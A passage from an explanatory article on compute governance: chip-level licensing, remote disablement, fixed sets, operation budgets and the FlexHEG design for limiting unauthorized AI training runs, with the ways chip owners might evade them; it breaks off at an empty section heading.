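# Remote Chip Disablement and Hardware Licensing as Nonviolent Enforcement Against Unauthorized AI Training

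## How an AI chip can be made to report, limit or refuse work

Remote chip disablement and hardware licensing are proposed ways of enforcing limits on artificial intelligence (AI) through the processors that do the computing. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Chipmakers can add functions to the silicon, or to the low-level software that starts the chip, to report how the owner uses it or restrict that use. Researchers call these functions hardware-enabled mechanisms. If a law or treaty banned training runs above a certain size, or required permission for them, such chips could expose or stop an unauthorized run without any government having to sabotage or bomb a data center.

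### Chips as a point of control

A model learns from data during training, which takes more computation than any other stage of development. Models have become more capable as developers have used more computation and data to train them. The computation used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), and GPT-4 took roughly a million times as much as the first GPT model, from 2018.

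No single chip can finish a large training run in a useful time. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number formats common in training, so one chip would need more than 3,000 years for such a run, while 100,000 chips at full speed would need less than two weeks. Developers therefore link chips in clusters. Each chip works on part of the data or the model and exchanges results with other chips over high-bandwidth connections throughout the run.

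This dependence on hardware is the main reason for proposals to control AI training by controlling chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, because a large cluster fills a data center and draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical chip, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Outsiders can also measure it, and its supply chain is very concentrated, with Nvidia dominant in design, TSMC of Taiwan in manufacturing and ASML of the Netherlands in the most advanced chipmaking machines. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centers also made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced, or about one in 400,000, so a rule could cover them without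 affecting phones and home computers.

Controlling chips is a better way to limit large training runs than to limit dangerous capabilities. Each year, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, and some specialized models never needed much. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins. They argued that controlling computing power works best on frontier developers, as long as the most capable models continue to need the largest clusters.

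### Origin of the proposals

The idea entered policy debate through American export controls. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules. Officials could not reliably tell who held a chip after export, so the controls applied to every buyer in a listed country, whatever the buyer intended. With the 2023 revision, the department also asked for technical proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models with worrying capabilities, which might be exempted from the controls.

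Two reports examined this question in January 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) on 8 January and announced it as a framework for "on-chip governance" (CNAS, 2024). Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote it in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They argued that leading chips already had much of the necessary functionality but lacked protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the hardware. They estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to add that protection.

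Ten days later the research institute RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), an 81-page working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. The paper responded to the department's offer, and its subtitle named the two export classifications from which a suitably equipped chip might be exempted. The paper described two mechanisms that could limit how buyers use American-designed chips, and the attacks each would face.

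More detailed designs followed. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a licensing scheme that existing chips might receive as a software update. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed building the check into the chip's circuitry, with thousands of small security blocks that each test for current authorization. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most, such as metering and enforcement on the chip itself, were the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records can already be used for monitoring.

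### Reporting, limiting and refusing

A chip that reports leaves its owner free to run any program but gives outsiders facts to check, which may include its identity, its location or the work it has done. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but the developers supply the figures themselves, and Ansari found no independent technical check on them in the EU, the United States or Britain. The H100 already has counters for operations, data transfers and power use. However, Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they can be manipulated through the chip's own software interfaces, so Ansari rates them as weak evidence against a determined cheat. To check location, a server at a known place can send the chip a challenge and time the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time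 sets a maximum distance between the two.

A limited chip keeps computing up to a ceiling, which may apply to its speed, its total number of operations or its networking. Kulp and colleagues suggested a "fixed set", a group of chips that exchange data freely with one another but only very slowly with anything outside. A hospital or a university could run such a group at full speed. But joining hundreds of groups for one enormous training run would be hard, at least with training methods that need fast connections between the groups. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version, in which each chip checks the identity of the chips it communicates with and caps their number. Only an authorized party can raise the cap.

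A chip can be made to refuse all work unless it has a license, a digitally signed message that lets that one chip do a stated amount of work. Aarne, Fist and Withers sketched a design in which a hardened security module on every data-center AI chip would block operation unless the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current license. Intel already sells similar licenses through its On Demand program, which lets customers unlock particular functions of chips they own.

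A chip's report has no effect until an official reads it and responds with an inspection, a fine or a halt to further sales, all of which take time. Refusal takes effect immediately, which makes it the strongest tool against a training run in progress but also the one most open to error and abuse. Regulators could combine these functions, for instance by withholding licenses from chips that fail a location check.

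### Stopping a chip that no signal can reach

The simplest off switch would be a shutdown command that a regulator sends to the chip. This works only if the chip's holder lets the message through. The holder controls the cables and the building, and can disconnect the data center from the internet, filter incoming traffic or put the machines behind metal shielding. The training run continues because its chips need to communicate only with one another. Disconnection is not suspicious in itself, since many AI developers want to isolate their most sensitive systems to protect them from theft.

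Proposals for disabling chips therefore tend to rely on a dead man's switch, a term from railways, where a train brakes if the driver lets go of a pedal or handle. The chip runs while new licenses keep arriving and stops when they run out, so the regulator can halt it by issuing no more. An owner who blocks all outside messages also blocks the licenses. The chip itself doesn't need a network connection. In Petrie's scheme, the owner of an isolated data center could collect the identity numbers of its chips, send them to the regulator, by email if necessary, and carry the licenses back in.

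This arrangement delays enforcement. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. At a billion cycles a second, that is about eleven and a half days of continuous use. A regulator who discovered a dangerous run on the first day would have to wait out the rest, and longer if the owner had saved up unused licenses. Shorter licenses reduce the wait, but every lawful user has to renew more often, and a fault at the regulator's end is more likely to interrupt their work.

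### The security features underneath

These schemes rely on a few techniques, most of them already used in phones and servers. One is replacing a chip's firmware, the low-level software stored on the chip or its board that controls how the hardware starts and runs. This lets a manufacturer change a chip's behavior without changing the hardware, for example by adding a license check to chips it has already sold.

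The customer might try to load different firmware with the check removed. Secure boot guards against this. When the chip powers on, it verifies that its maker approved the firmware and will not start otherwise, much as an iPhone accepts only legitimate versions of its operating system. In the H100, a separate security device verifies the firmware before the main processor can start.

Old firmware is a subtler problem because the maker did approve it. Suppose version 12 introduces the license check and the owner reinstalls version 11. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up, which can be built from microscopic fuses that blow permanently. When the counter is at 12, the chip rejects earlier versions. Rollback protection doesn't help if version 12 itself has a flaw. Petrie pointed out that a chip remains vulnerable to that flaw indefinitely if its owner never installs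 version 13.

The approval is a public-key signature, which depends on two mathematically related numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot make a new one. If the regulator licenses a chip for 10¹⁵ cycles and the owner changes the number to 10¹⁸, the signature no longer matches the text and the chip rejects the license.

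A signature proves who wrote a message, but a copy of an old message still passes the signature check. To prevent reuse, a chip can include a nonce, a number used once, in each request. If the chip sends the random number 4821, the regulator signs a reply containing 4821, and the chip accepts it. If the owner replays that reply the next day, after the chip has sent 9306, the chip rejects it because the numbers don't match.

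Attestation also uses signatures, but the chip is the signer. Each chip holds its own private key, and the manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public key. A regulator can then remotely check a signed statement that a certain chip runs version 12 and that its counter no longer permits version 11. Google uses a similar method to verify that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

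Confidential computing runs programs in a sealed area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which hides code and data even from the machine's operator. The H100 supports this by encrypting traffic between itself and the rest of the server. With further development, a company might use the technique to prove that a training run did not use a forbidden dataset, without handing over the data or the model.

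All of these protections depend on a few secrets and counters inside the hardware. If an owner can extract a chip's private key, a machine in a different country can pose as that chip and answer challenges. If the owner can reset the record of used licenses, they can reuse one license indefinitely. O'Gara and colleagues observed that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker and have unlimited time alone with the device.

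### Three kinds of opponent

How strong the protection must be depends on who wants to break it. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian front company to buy 2,400 AI chips through a reseller. The chips went first to a data center in Malaysia, where inspectors could see them, and then to China. A smuggler like this needs chips that work on arrival, and has little use for an attack that takes a specialist a week per chip.

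A well-funded company, or a covert project with similar means, can afford the specialist and the laboratory. It still fears discovery, because it could lose its license, its supply of new chips or its secrecy. It also has to repeat any physical attack across the whole cluster, so Petrie treats cheap methods that work on thousands of chips at once as the most important to prevent. A stolen signing key is far more useful to it than a delicate physical attack on one circuit board.

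The hardest case is a state that openly holds the chips. It can seize a data center, expel the inspectors and assign its best engineers to break the chips' protections. Aarne, Fist and Withers drew a similar scale of "minimally", "covertly" and "openly" adversarial settings, though a smuggler straddles the first two, because it hides as a covert project does but lacks the budget of one. Tamper-evident hardware, on which an attack leaves traces that an inspector can find, may be enough against an opponent who fears being caught. The traces are of little use against a state that doesn't care about being caught, so the hardware has to be tamper-resistant, meaning so difficult to alter that the attack fails or costs too much.

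## The case for chips that stop without a license

An ordinary export license is granted once, before the sale. After the chips leave the country, the government relies on inspectors, informants and the buyer's honesty. Offline licensing would use signed digital licenses that expire, so the buyer would have to keep renewing permission throughout the chip's working life.

### Stolen chips, smuggled chips and dangerous training runs

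The argument is easiest to see with smuggling. Suppose the front company that bought 2,400 chips for a data center in Malaysia had received chips that stop without a license. After moving them to China, it would still have to apply for a new license for every chip every week or so, in the name of a data center that no longer held them. A single surprise inspection would reveal the empty racks. The regulator would then stop issuing licenses for those chips, and they would stop working soon afterwards, wherever they were. A thief would have even more trouble, because any application would identify the chip as stolen. Petrie concluded that stolen chips would not work for long and that smuggled ones would need a steady supply of false applications.

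The iPhone is a rough precedent. Its check on its operating system helps deter theft (CNAS 2024). Licensing would go further, since an iPhone doesn't need new permission from Apple every week to keep working.

The same mechanism works on lawfully acquired chips. If testers found that a new kind of model could help build biological weapons, a regulator could withhold licenses for one company's chips, or for everyone's, until it understood the danger. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, called offline licensing a controllable pause button for this reason, and stressed that it works even on hardware that companies have already installed. (One of the researchers works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.) CNAS described a narrower use, against owners who bought chips in breach of an export agreement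 or who refuse a legally required check.

With these chips, a regulator can stop a training run nonviolently by letting the licenses expire. It doesn't have to find the data center, enter it or damage it, as long as it issued the licenses for a short enough period.

 

Proponents often compare chip licensing with arms control. In a press interview that CNAS (2024) reproduced, Tim Fist, who co-wrote *Secure, Governable Chips*, cited the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests and argued that treaties limiting such tests depend on them. The comparison fits chips that report their use better than chips that stop working without a license, because seismometers can detect an explosion but cannot prevent one.

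Licensing could also benefit chipmakers commercially, because a government that trusts the lock could allow sales it now forbids. CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department promise chipmakers future access to export markets if they build in a stated set of security features, which would fund the research without public money. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists offline licensing among the features that could enforce limits on who uses an exported chip and where. But O'Gara and colleagues cautioned that governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before rolling back existing controls. They thought licensing could more realistically keep controls from spreading to more countries.

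### Petrie's firmware design

In 2024, Petrie set out to design the simplest version that a chipmaker could deliver quickly, if possible as an update to chips already in use. His license is a small file with three entries: the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the one chip it covers, and the license's serial number. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, so an owner cannot replace that key without breaking the manufacturer's signature on the firmware.

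The chip then works through these steps:

1. It powers on, verifies its firmware and looks in its own memory for a license.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number (a negative one would fail) and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no license passes, it displays an error message asking for one and does no computing.
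4. If a license passes, it records the serial number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter. The owner can now use the chip normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license.

Suppose chip 7 has used licenses up to number 41 and its owner loads number 42. The chip accepts it. If the owner copies the license to chip 8, the identity check fails, and if the owner edits it to name chip 8, the signature check fails. Loading license 42 into chip 7 again also fails, because 42 is no longer higher than the last number used.

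Petrie's sample license of 10¹⁵ cycles would last about 6.8 days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. A cluster of 100,000 such chips in constant use would need about 5.4 million licenses a year, so software would have to handle nearly all the requests. Petrie expected this automation and thought owners would prefer it to giving a regulator remote access to their machines.

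He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track time in use, which is easy to write into a regulation. A chip may also have several clocks, and comparing them could reveal tampering. But a cycle count doesn't reveal what program the chip is running. A chip that answers customers' questions uses up its license as fast as one in a forbidden training run, so the regulator has to base its licensing decisions on what it knows about the owner.

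### Used licenses and saved licenses

The scheme fails if a chip loses its record of which licenses it has used. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place for this record because an outsider can rewrite it. Signing the record doesn't solve this, because the owner could copy the memory before using license 42 and restore the copy afterwards, and the old signature would still be valid.

Petrie preferred to record licenses with the same kind of one-way fuses that protect against old firmware, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If each license uses one fuse and the chip has 100 to spare, 6.8-day licenses would use them all in less than two years. For the fuses to last five years, each license would have to cover about 18 days. Power cuts make this worse, because the chip loses whatever remains on its meter when it switches off and needs a new license when it restarts.

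His alternative needs no record, because the chip requests a new license with a nonce at every start. This prevents licenses from being reused, but it complicates the system and makes every restart depend on reaching the regulator.

Saved licenses cause a different problem. They are genuine and unused, so a chip that works correctly will accept them. An owner who had saved ten per chip could keep running the chips for 68 days after the regulator stopped issuing more. Petrie proposes that the regulator grant a new license only after receiving a signed statement from the chip that it has used its earlier ones.

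Even without a stockpile, a license can last too long to stop a training run. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 11.6 days. Two of Petrie's sample licenses per chip cover 13.6 days, so a developer with one license in use and one in reserve could finish before the lock took effect. Real runs are slower, and at 40 percent of full speed this one would take 29 days and more than four licenses per chip. A regulator that noticed the run would then have time to intervene.

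One-day licenses would cut the wait to a day, and in that time those 100,000 chips could do at most 9 percent of the run. But they would burn 365 fuses a year on every chip. Given the memory Petrie thought available, short licenses are practical only in the version that sends a new request each time. He left the license length to regulators, and O'Gara and colleagues list it as an open research question.

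### What the H100 provides and how long the work would take

Petrie rated two hardware features as essential: verified firmware with rollback protection, and memory that an attacker cannot easily change. He inferred from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has both. The brief lists rollback protection, which requires protected memory to store the lowest permitted version number, but it doesn't give the amount of that memory that is free. Petrie ranked signed reports of license use, duplicate meters and tamper detection as less important, though without signed reports a regulator has little defense against stockpiling.

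He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that the firmware could reach new and existing chips within a year. He gave two to four years for a version built into hardware. He called the firmware figures rough because the relevant details of AI chips are not public. In support of them, he noted that Nvidia had restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards in 2021, which was probably harder because those cards had to distinguish mining from other work, while a licensed chip only has to count.

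On that timetable the firmware could have been in use by spring 2025, but no chipmaker appears to have released it. In September 2025 Petrie still referred to it as a proposal. That month Al Ramiah and colleagues repeated his estimate of "within a year" and rated the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low. O'Gara, Petrie and colleagues described research on hardware licensing for AI as "currently nascent". Intel's paid licenses show that a chip can unlock functions when it receives a signed file, but Intel's customers have far less reason to attack the lock than a smuggler would. Representative Bill Foster planned a licensing bill in Congress, which might have forced chipmakers to act.

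The missing year doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because the estimate covered the engineering and assumed a manufacturer willing to do it. The estimate could still be wrong, but nobody outside the chipmakers can test it properly.

Owners of chips already sold would need an extra reason to install the update. Petrie suggested requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. These incentives work on a company that expects to keep buying from the same supplier, but have little effect on an owner who already has enough chips and never installs the update.

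### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

In the RAND working paper, Kulp and colleagues divided a licensing system into the license, a meter and a "throttling action", which is what the chip does when it has no valid license. O'Gara and colleagues explain that this action could shut the chip down completely or reduce its capacity. It could also restrict only one function, such as moving data to and from memory.

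With a floor of 1 percent of normal performance, 100,000 chips that could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 11.6 days at full speed would need more than three years, which for most purposes is equivalent to a halt. But an owner whose renewal was late because of a clerical error could still save work, run diagnostics and load the new license. The floor becomes less effective as the number of chips grows, because a million chips at 1 percent do as much arithmetic as 10,000 at full speed.

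*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and three colleagues, proposes a less restrictive version of the same idea. A secure unit beside the AI chip would enforce rules that the parties have agreed on. Requiring a license for all use would amount to a remote off switch, but the unit could always allow a basic set of safe actions. It could also require a license only for particular activities, or approval for one specific action.

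The choice of meter matters as much as the choice of penalty. Kulp and colleagues listed running time, energy, arithmetic operations and data transferred to memory as possible measures. Traffic between chips is another. It is a better sign of a large training run than clock cycles, though chips that work together to serve one large model also exchange data. Using several measures makes tampering harder and lets a regulator change how much each one counts if training methods change.

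### A lock in thousands of places

The firmware design has one license check and one meter, so an attacker who defeats either has unlocked the chip. Petrie's second design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs. One block might perform additions, and another might route data, sending a packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If enough blocks are locked, the chip's results are useless.

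Each block runs its own version of the licensing procedure. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random nonce, which the owner sends to the authorizer. The authorizer signs a license for that nonce and returns it, and the block checks the signature against a public key hardwired into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the allowance rises by a set amount. Each operation the block permits reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops permitting operations when the allowance reaches zero.

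In computer security, a defender usually has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one to succeed. Here the attacker has to defeat most of the blocks on each of thousands of chips without damaging the working circuits beside them. It is unclear whether a state with its own laboratories could do this, but the public-key version at least stores no secret on the chip that an attacker could steal.

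The blocks would use a small share of a chip's transistors. A published circuit for checking signatures uses about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors at four per gate. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that a whole block would need 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, equal to 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. These figures don't show how easily engineers could fit the blocks among the chip's other circuits, and Petrie acknowledged that the blocks could complicate the physical layout.

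Security also depends on nonces not repeating, since a repeated nonce would let an owner reuse an old license. Each nonce has 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. The paper assumes a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses per block per day for five years, and calculates a total of 36 × 10¹² licenses. Those inputs give 3.65 × 10¹². The printed total would be about right for ten thousand blocks per chip, the number in the area estimate. With either total, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is at most about 1 in 10²⁵, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the paper's conclusion.

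The amount of data is a more practical concern. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, which is about right for a chip with close to a thousand blocks. A chip with ten thousand blocks would produce 160 kilobytes, so a cluster of 100,000 such chips would produce 16 gigabytes at every renewal. In the firmware design, the owner of an isolated data center could email a list of identity numbers, but in this design someone would have to carry gigabytes of random numbers out of the building. Random numbers look just like encrypted data, so they could hide stolen secrets. Petrie recognized that operators of isolated data centers might object.

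Stockpiling becomes harder, because a saved license stops working once the chip restarts and generates new nonces. An owner could still request licenses early and build up a large allowance on a running chip, but the authorizer would see the requests and could refuse them. However, every restart needs new approval. Petrie suggested licenses lasting days, so that a broken connection would not stop lawful work, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Longer licenses would also give a forbidden run more time to continue.

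He also proposed mixing several kinds of block, so that one mistake would not compromise them all. Some would replace the random number with a counter, using about 2,000 one-way fuses for five years of daily licenses. Others would use secret-key encryption, in case quantum computers break today's public-key signatures.

One variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each license must reveal the 50 that the block requests. After 100 licenses, an eavesdropper knows at most half of the secret and must guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. At one attempt per second, trying every combination would take about a year.

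Researchers have built the signature circuits and random number generators separately, but the security block that combines them, and the chip containing thousands of such blocks, exist only as a design. Turning the design into a product would take several years and the cooperation of a leading chip designer, and the new chips would then have to replace the old ones. An update can repair a faulty license check in firmware, but a fault in the blocks' circuits could stop lawful users from running their chips, and fixing it would require replacing the chips.

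## The case for limiting large training runs and leaving other uses alone

A treaty against training runs above 10²⁶ operations would leave almost every other use of AI chips lawful. A license lock on the whole chip would still require every owner to get permission for those uses, and a long failure at the regulator's end would stop a hospital's image model along with the forbidden run. Some designers of such locks, including Petrie, Aarne and Kulp, have also worked on narrower restrictions that would apply only to the size or kind of computation an agreement forbids.

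In October 2023, the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, asked for hardware designs that would block only large training runs and still allow small and medium-scale training (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Hardware could make this distinction only because the runs differ in size. CNAS (2024) pointed out that training a leading general-purpose model cost-effectively takes thousands to tens of thousands of export-controlled chips, which makes enforcement relatively tractable.

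### Fixed sets

RAND's fixed set allows fast connections only within a group of chips chosen in advance. An earlier example from BIS allowed up to 256 AI chips in a set and limited the data entering it, leaving it, or both to 1 gigabyte a second.

A set of 256 H100 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, can do about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year of uninterrupted work. That is enough for many scientific and commercial models but below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and the chips would need more than 12 years to reach 10²⁶.

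To match a cluster of 100,000 chips, a developer would have to join 391 sets, and the slow connections between sets would hold back training. If a model has 500 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each takes up two bytes, the corrections total a terabyte. Sending them out of a set at 1 gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes. In conventional training, the chips exchange corrections after every step, and a step takes seconds. Newer methods weaken this limit by exchanging corrections less often. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt the limit's long-term usefulness for that reason, although they include fixed sets in their own proposal.

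Enforcing the boundary requires each chip to have a private key in protected hardware to prove its identity to the others. The chips would also check for altered firmware or extra chips in the set, and stop working if they found any. But chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question how an owner could securely replace a failed chip in a fixed set.

The adjustable version, whose cap an authorized party can raise, requires a count of the connected chips. Cluster management software has that information, but an owner may be able to easily tamper with the software. A processor in one server can detect only its own connections, and a network switch can detect only the devices plugged into it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves a chip. A chip without the right key would receive only scrambled data, so a regulator could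 limit the cluster by limiting the supply of decryption keys. The encryption would also protect a company's model from theft, which gives chipmakers a commercial reason to add it.

A few compromised devices might be enough to defeat a network limit by carrying results between clusters that are supposed to be separate, whereas an attacker has to unlock every chip to defeat a license lock. Network limits also affect uses other than AI, such as a climate simulation on 5,000 chips, which needs fast connections too. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth would prevent the largest training runs without harming legitimate high-performance computing.

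### Budgets of operations

A meter could count a chip's operations and stop the chip once its budget is used up. Ansari compares three places to put the meter. Using the H100's existing counters would be the cheapest and the least secure against cheating. Spreading the meter across thousands of small blocks, as in Petrie's embedded off-switch, provides redundancy but leaves the blocks exposed across the chip. A separate processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to protect physically, but everything depends on that one processor.

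Wherever the meter is, it measures one chip, while an agreement limits a whole training run. A cap of 10²⁶ operations on each chip would be meaningless, because no chip would ever reach it. The regulator has to divide the limit by the number of chips that might work together:

| Chips working together | Budget per chip for a total of 10²⁶ operations | Time to use it up at full speed |
|---|---|---|
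| 1,000 | 10²³ | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 10²² | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 10²¹ | 11.6 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10²⁰ | 28 hours |

Suppose the regulator sets chip budgets with clusters of 100,000 chips in mind, allowing each chip 10²¹ operations. A university with 1,000 chips would use up its budgets in less than 12 days, after 10²⁴ operations, or 1 percent of what the agreement allows for a single run. A company with 300,000 chips could complete a run at three times the limit without any chip exceeding its budget. Renewing the budgets every month would help the university, but the company could then save its half-trained model and continue the next month.

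A limit on cluster speed has a similar gap. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often cite a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster half that size would fall below the limit and could still finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 23 days at full speed.

To enforce a cap on a training run, the chips need a running total of the computation done across the whole run. Each chip has to report its contribution to the others in a form that the owner cannot falsify.

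### FlexHEG and rules that can change

The most ambitious proposal for this is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, conceived by David Dalrymple, a researcher at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. It also requires that the people who make the rules be able to change them without changing the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and Dalrymple's agency commissioned a fuller study that appeared in 2025.

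In the design, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, general-purpose "guarantee processor". All data and instructions going to or from the chip pass through this processor, so it can measure the work, encrypt the results and sign statements about them. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a circuit erases the secret keys and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. The designers keep that circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

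The rules are in the guarantee processor's firmware. Suppose a group of states first forbids runs above 10²⁶ operations without approval and later finds that one type of model is dangerous at 10²⁵. They could sign new firmware with a lower limit for that type, and every chip would apply it after the update. The parties decide in advance whose signatures an update needs, such as the owner's alone or those of a majority of states. An owner could refuse to install the update, so the design allows for regular deadlines, for example every three months, after which the processor blocks any chip that has not updated.

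That deadline gives FlexHEG the kind of off switch it was meant to improve on, because whoever controls the updates can withhold them to stop the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* offers two ways to soften this. A chip whose rules have expired could keep working under a simple baseline, such as a maximum cluster size. Or the parties could leave out enforcement and use the processor only to prove what the chips have done.

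Rival states would have to trust the same device, so the designers want its plans and source code to be public. Published plans don't prove that a factory followed them, so inspectors would take sample components apart, compare them with the plans, and monitor the factories.

The running total comes from signed "receipts" that accompany each intermediate result. If three chips contribute 4, 5 and 6 units of work to a result, its receipt records 15. The next chip adds its own work and passes the total on, until the finished model has a receipt for the whole run. The owner can then show an inspector a simpler statement, for example that the total is below 10²⁶, without revealing the exact figure or the model.

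Adding up totals can count the same work twice. Suppose the chips do 10 units of work to partly train a model, and two groups continue from that model, one doing 2 more units and the other 3. When the groups merge their results, their receipts show 12 and 13, which add up to 25, although the chips did only 15 units of work. The receipts therefore have to record the source of each part of the work as well as the amount.

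Receipts could also show that a forbidden run did not take place. At full speed, 100,000 H100s can do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If the owner's receipts for permitted work cover 2.4 × 10²⁶, about 2 × 10²⁵ is unexplained. That is too little for a run of 10²⁶, but the same gap every month would add up to one in a little over five months. Chips often work below full speed, so an inspector would also need proof of how much of the gap was idle time.

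Dalrymple originally wanted the device to check every rule by itself and send nothing to any authority. He also wanted the rules to limit future rules, so that no government could later add surveillance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which he co-wrote, concluded that this was probably infeasible for early versions. It would require a formal definition of a "backdoor" and a permanent, error-free layer of firmware. Early devices would probably also need physical inspections, which would require a register of where the chips are.

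*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers versions ranging from new chips to changes in firmware or software alone. One option is to use the network controller that already connects a server to the rest of the cluster as the guarantee processor. That would be easier to build than a sealed unit for each chip, but early systems of this kind might rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical security. The designers say they are confident that some version is feasible, though high physical security could take several years. According to Ansari, no one has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

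### Telling training from inference

All of these restrictions are meant to stop large training runs but allow inference, the use of a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions. The two rely on much the same arithmetic, but a conventional training run is recognizable from the outside because it keeps many chips steadily busy and they exchange corrections in regular patterns. Ansari reports that software trained on records from an MIT supercomputer used signs such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model.

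Even with that accuracy, most alarms could be false if forbidden work is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 large jobs are training runs, and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind of job correctly. It finds 95 of the training runs but also flags 495 innocent jobs, so about five out of six alarms are false. The test also involved users who had no reason to hide their work. An owner trying to avoid detection could add irrelevant computation or divide a job among several data centers, and Ansari found no systematic test of accuracy against deliberate evasion.

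Newer training methods make it harder to distinguish training from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to make good attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, which by a common rule of thumb takes about two operations per parameter for each piece of text, while training on that text takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, inference accounts for 25 percent of the operations. If the developer keeps one attempt in eight, it accounts for 73 percent.

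A rule that spares inference also spares part of training, because developers now use inference chips to generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, raised this problem in a dispute over exporting Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The H20 is optimized for inference and was mostly exempt from American export controls. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argued that the controls dated from a time when inference played little part in building frontier models.

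Limiting bandwidth between fixed sets of chips would do little to slow the generation of attempts. A 10,000-word attempt takes up about 60 kilobytes, so a connection of 1 gigabyte per second could carry more than 16,000 attempts each second. The sets would need a fresh copy of the model from time to time, but they would not have to exchange corrections. The limit would still slow the adjustment of a very large model, which needs many closely connected chips.

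A budget of operations must specify which operations count. If it excludes those a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, a developer can do most of a large run without counting it toward the budget. If it includes all inference, a company with many customers may need permission to serve them, and the restriction is nearly as blunt as a lock on the whole chip.

FlexHEG could in principle avoid this choice, because a receipt could follow the text from the chip that generated it to the chip that trains on it. But text is easy to copy, so someone could save the attempts to an ordinary file and later present them as training data with no history. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes hidden computation in supposed training data as an open but probably solvable problem.

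Ansari wrote in 2026 that the boundary between training and inference might stop being reliable for regulation, and that nobody had yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference. A chip can probably detect a conventional training run if its owner isn't disguising it, but it cannot determine whether an answer is for a customer or for a training set, because that depends on what the owner does with the text afterwards.

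### Nvidia's mining limiter and Intel On Demand

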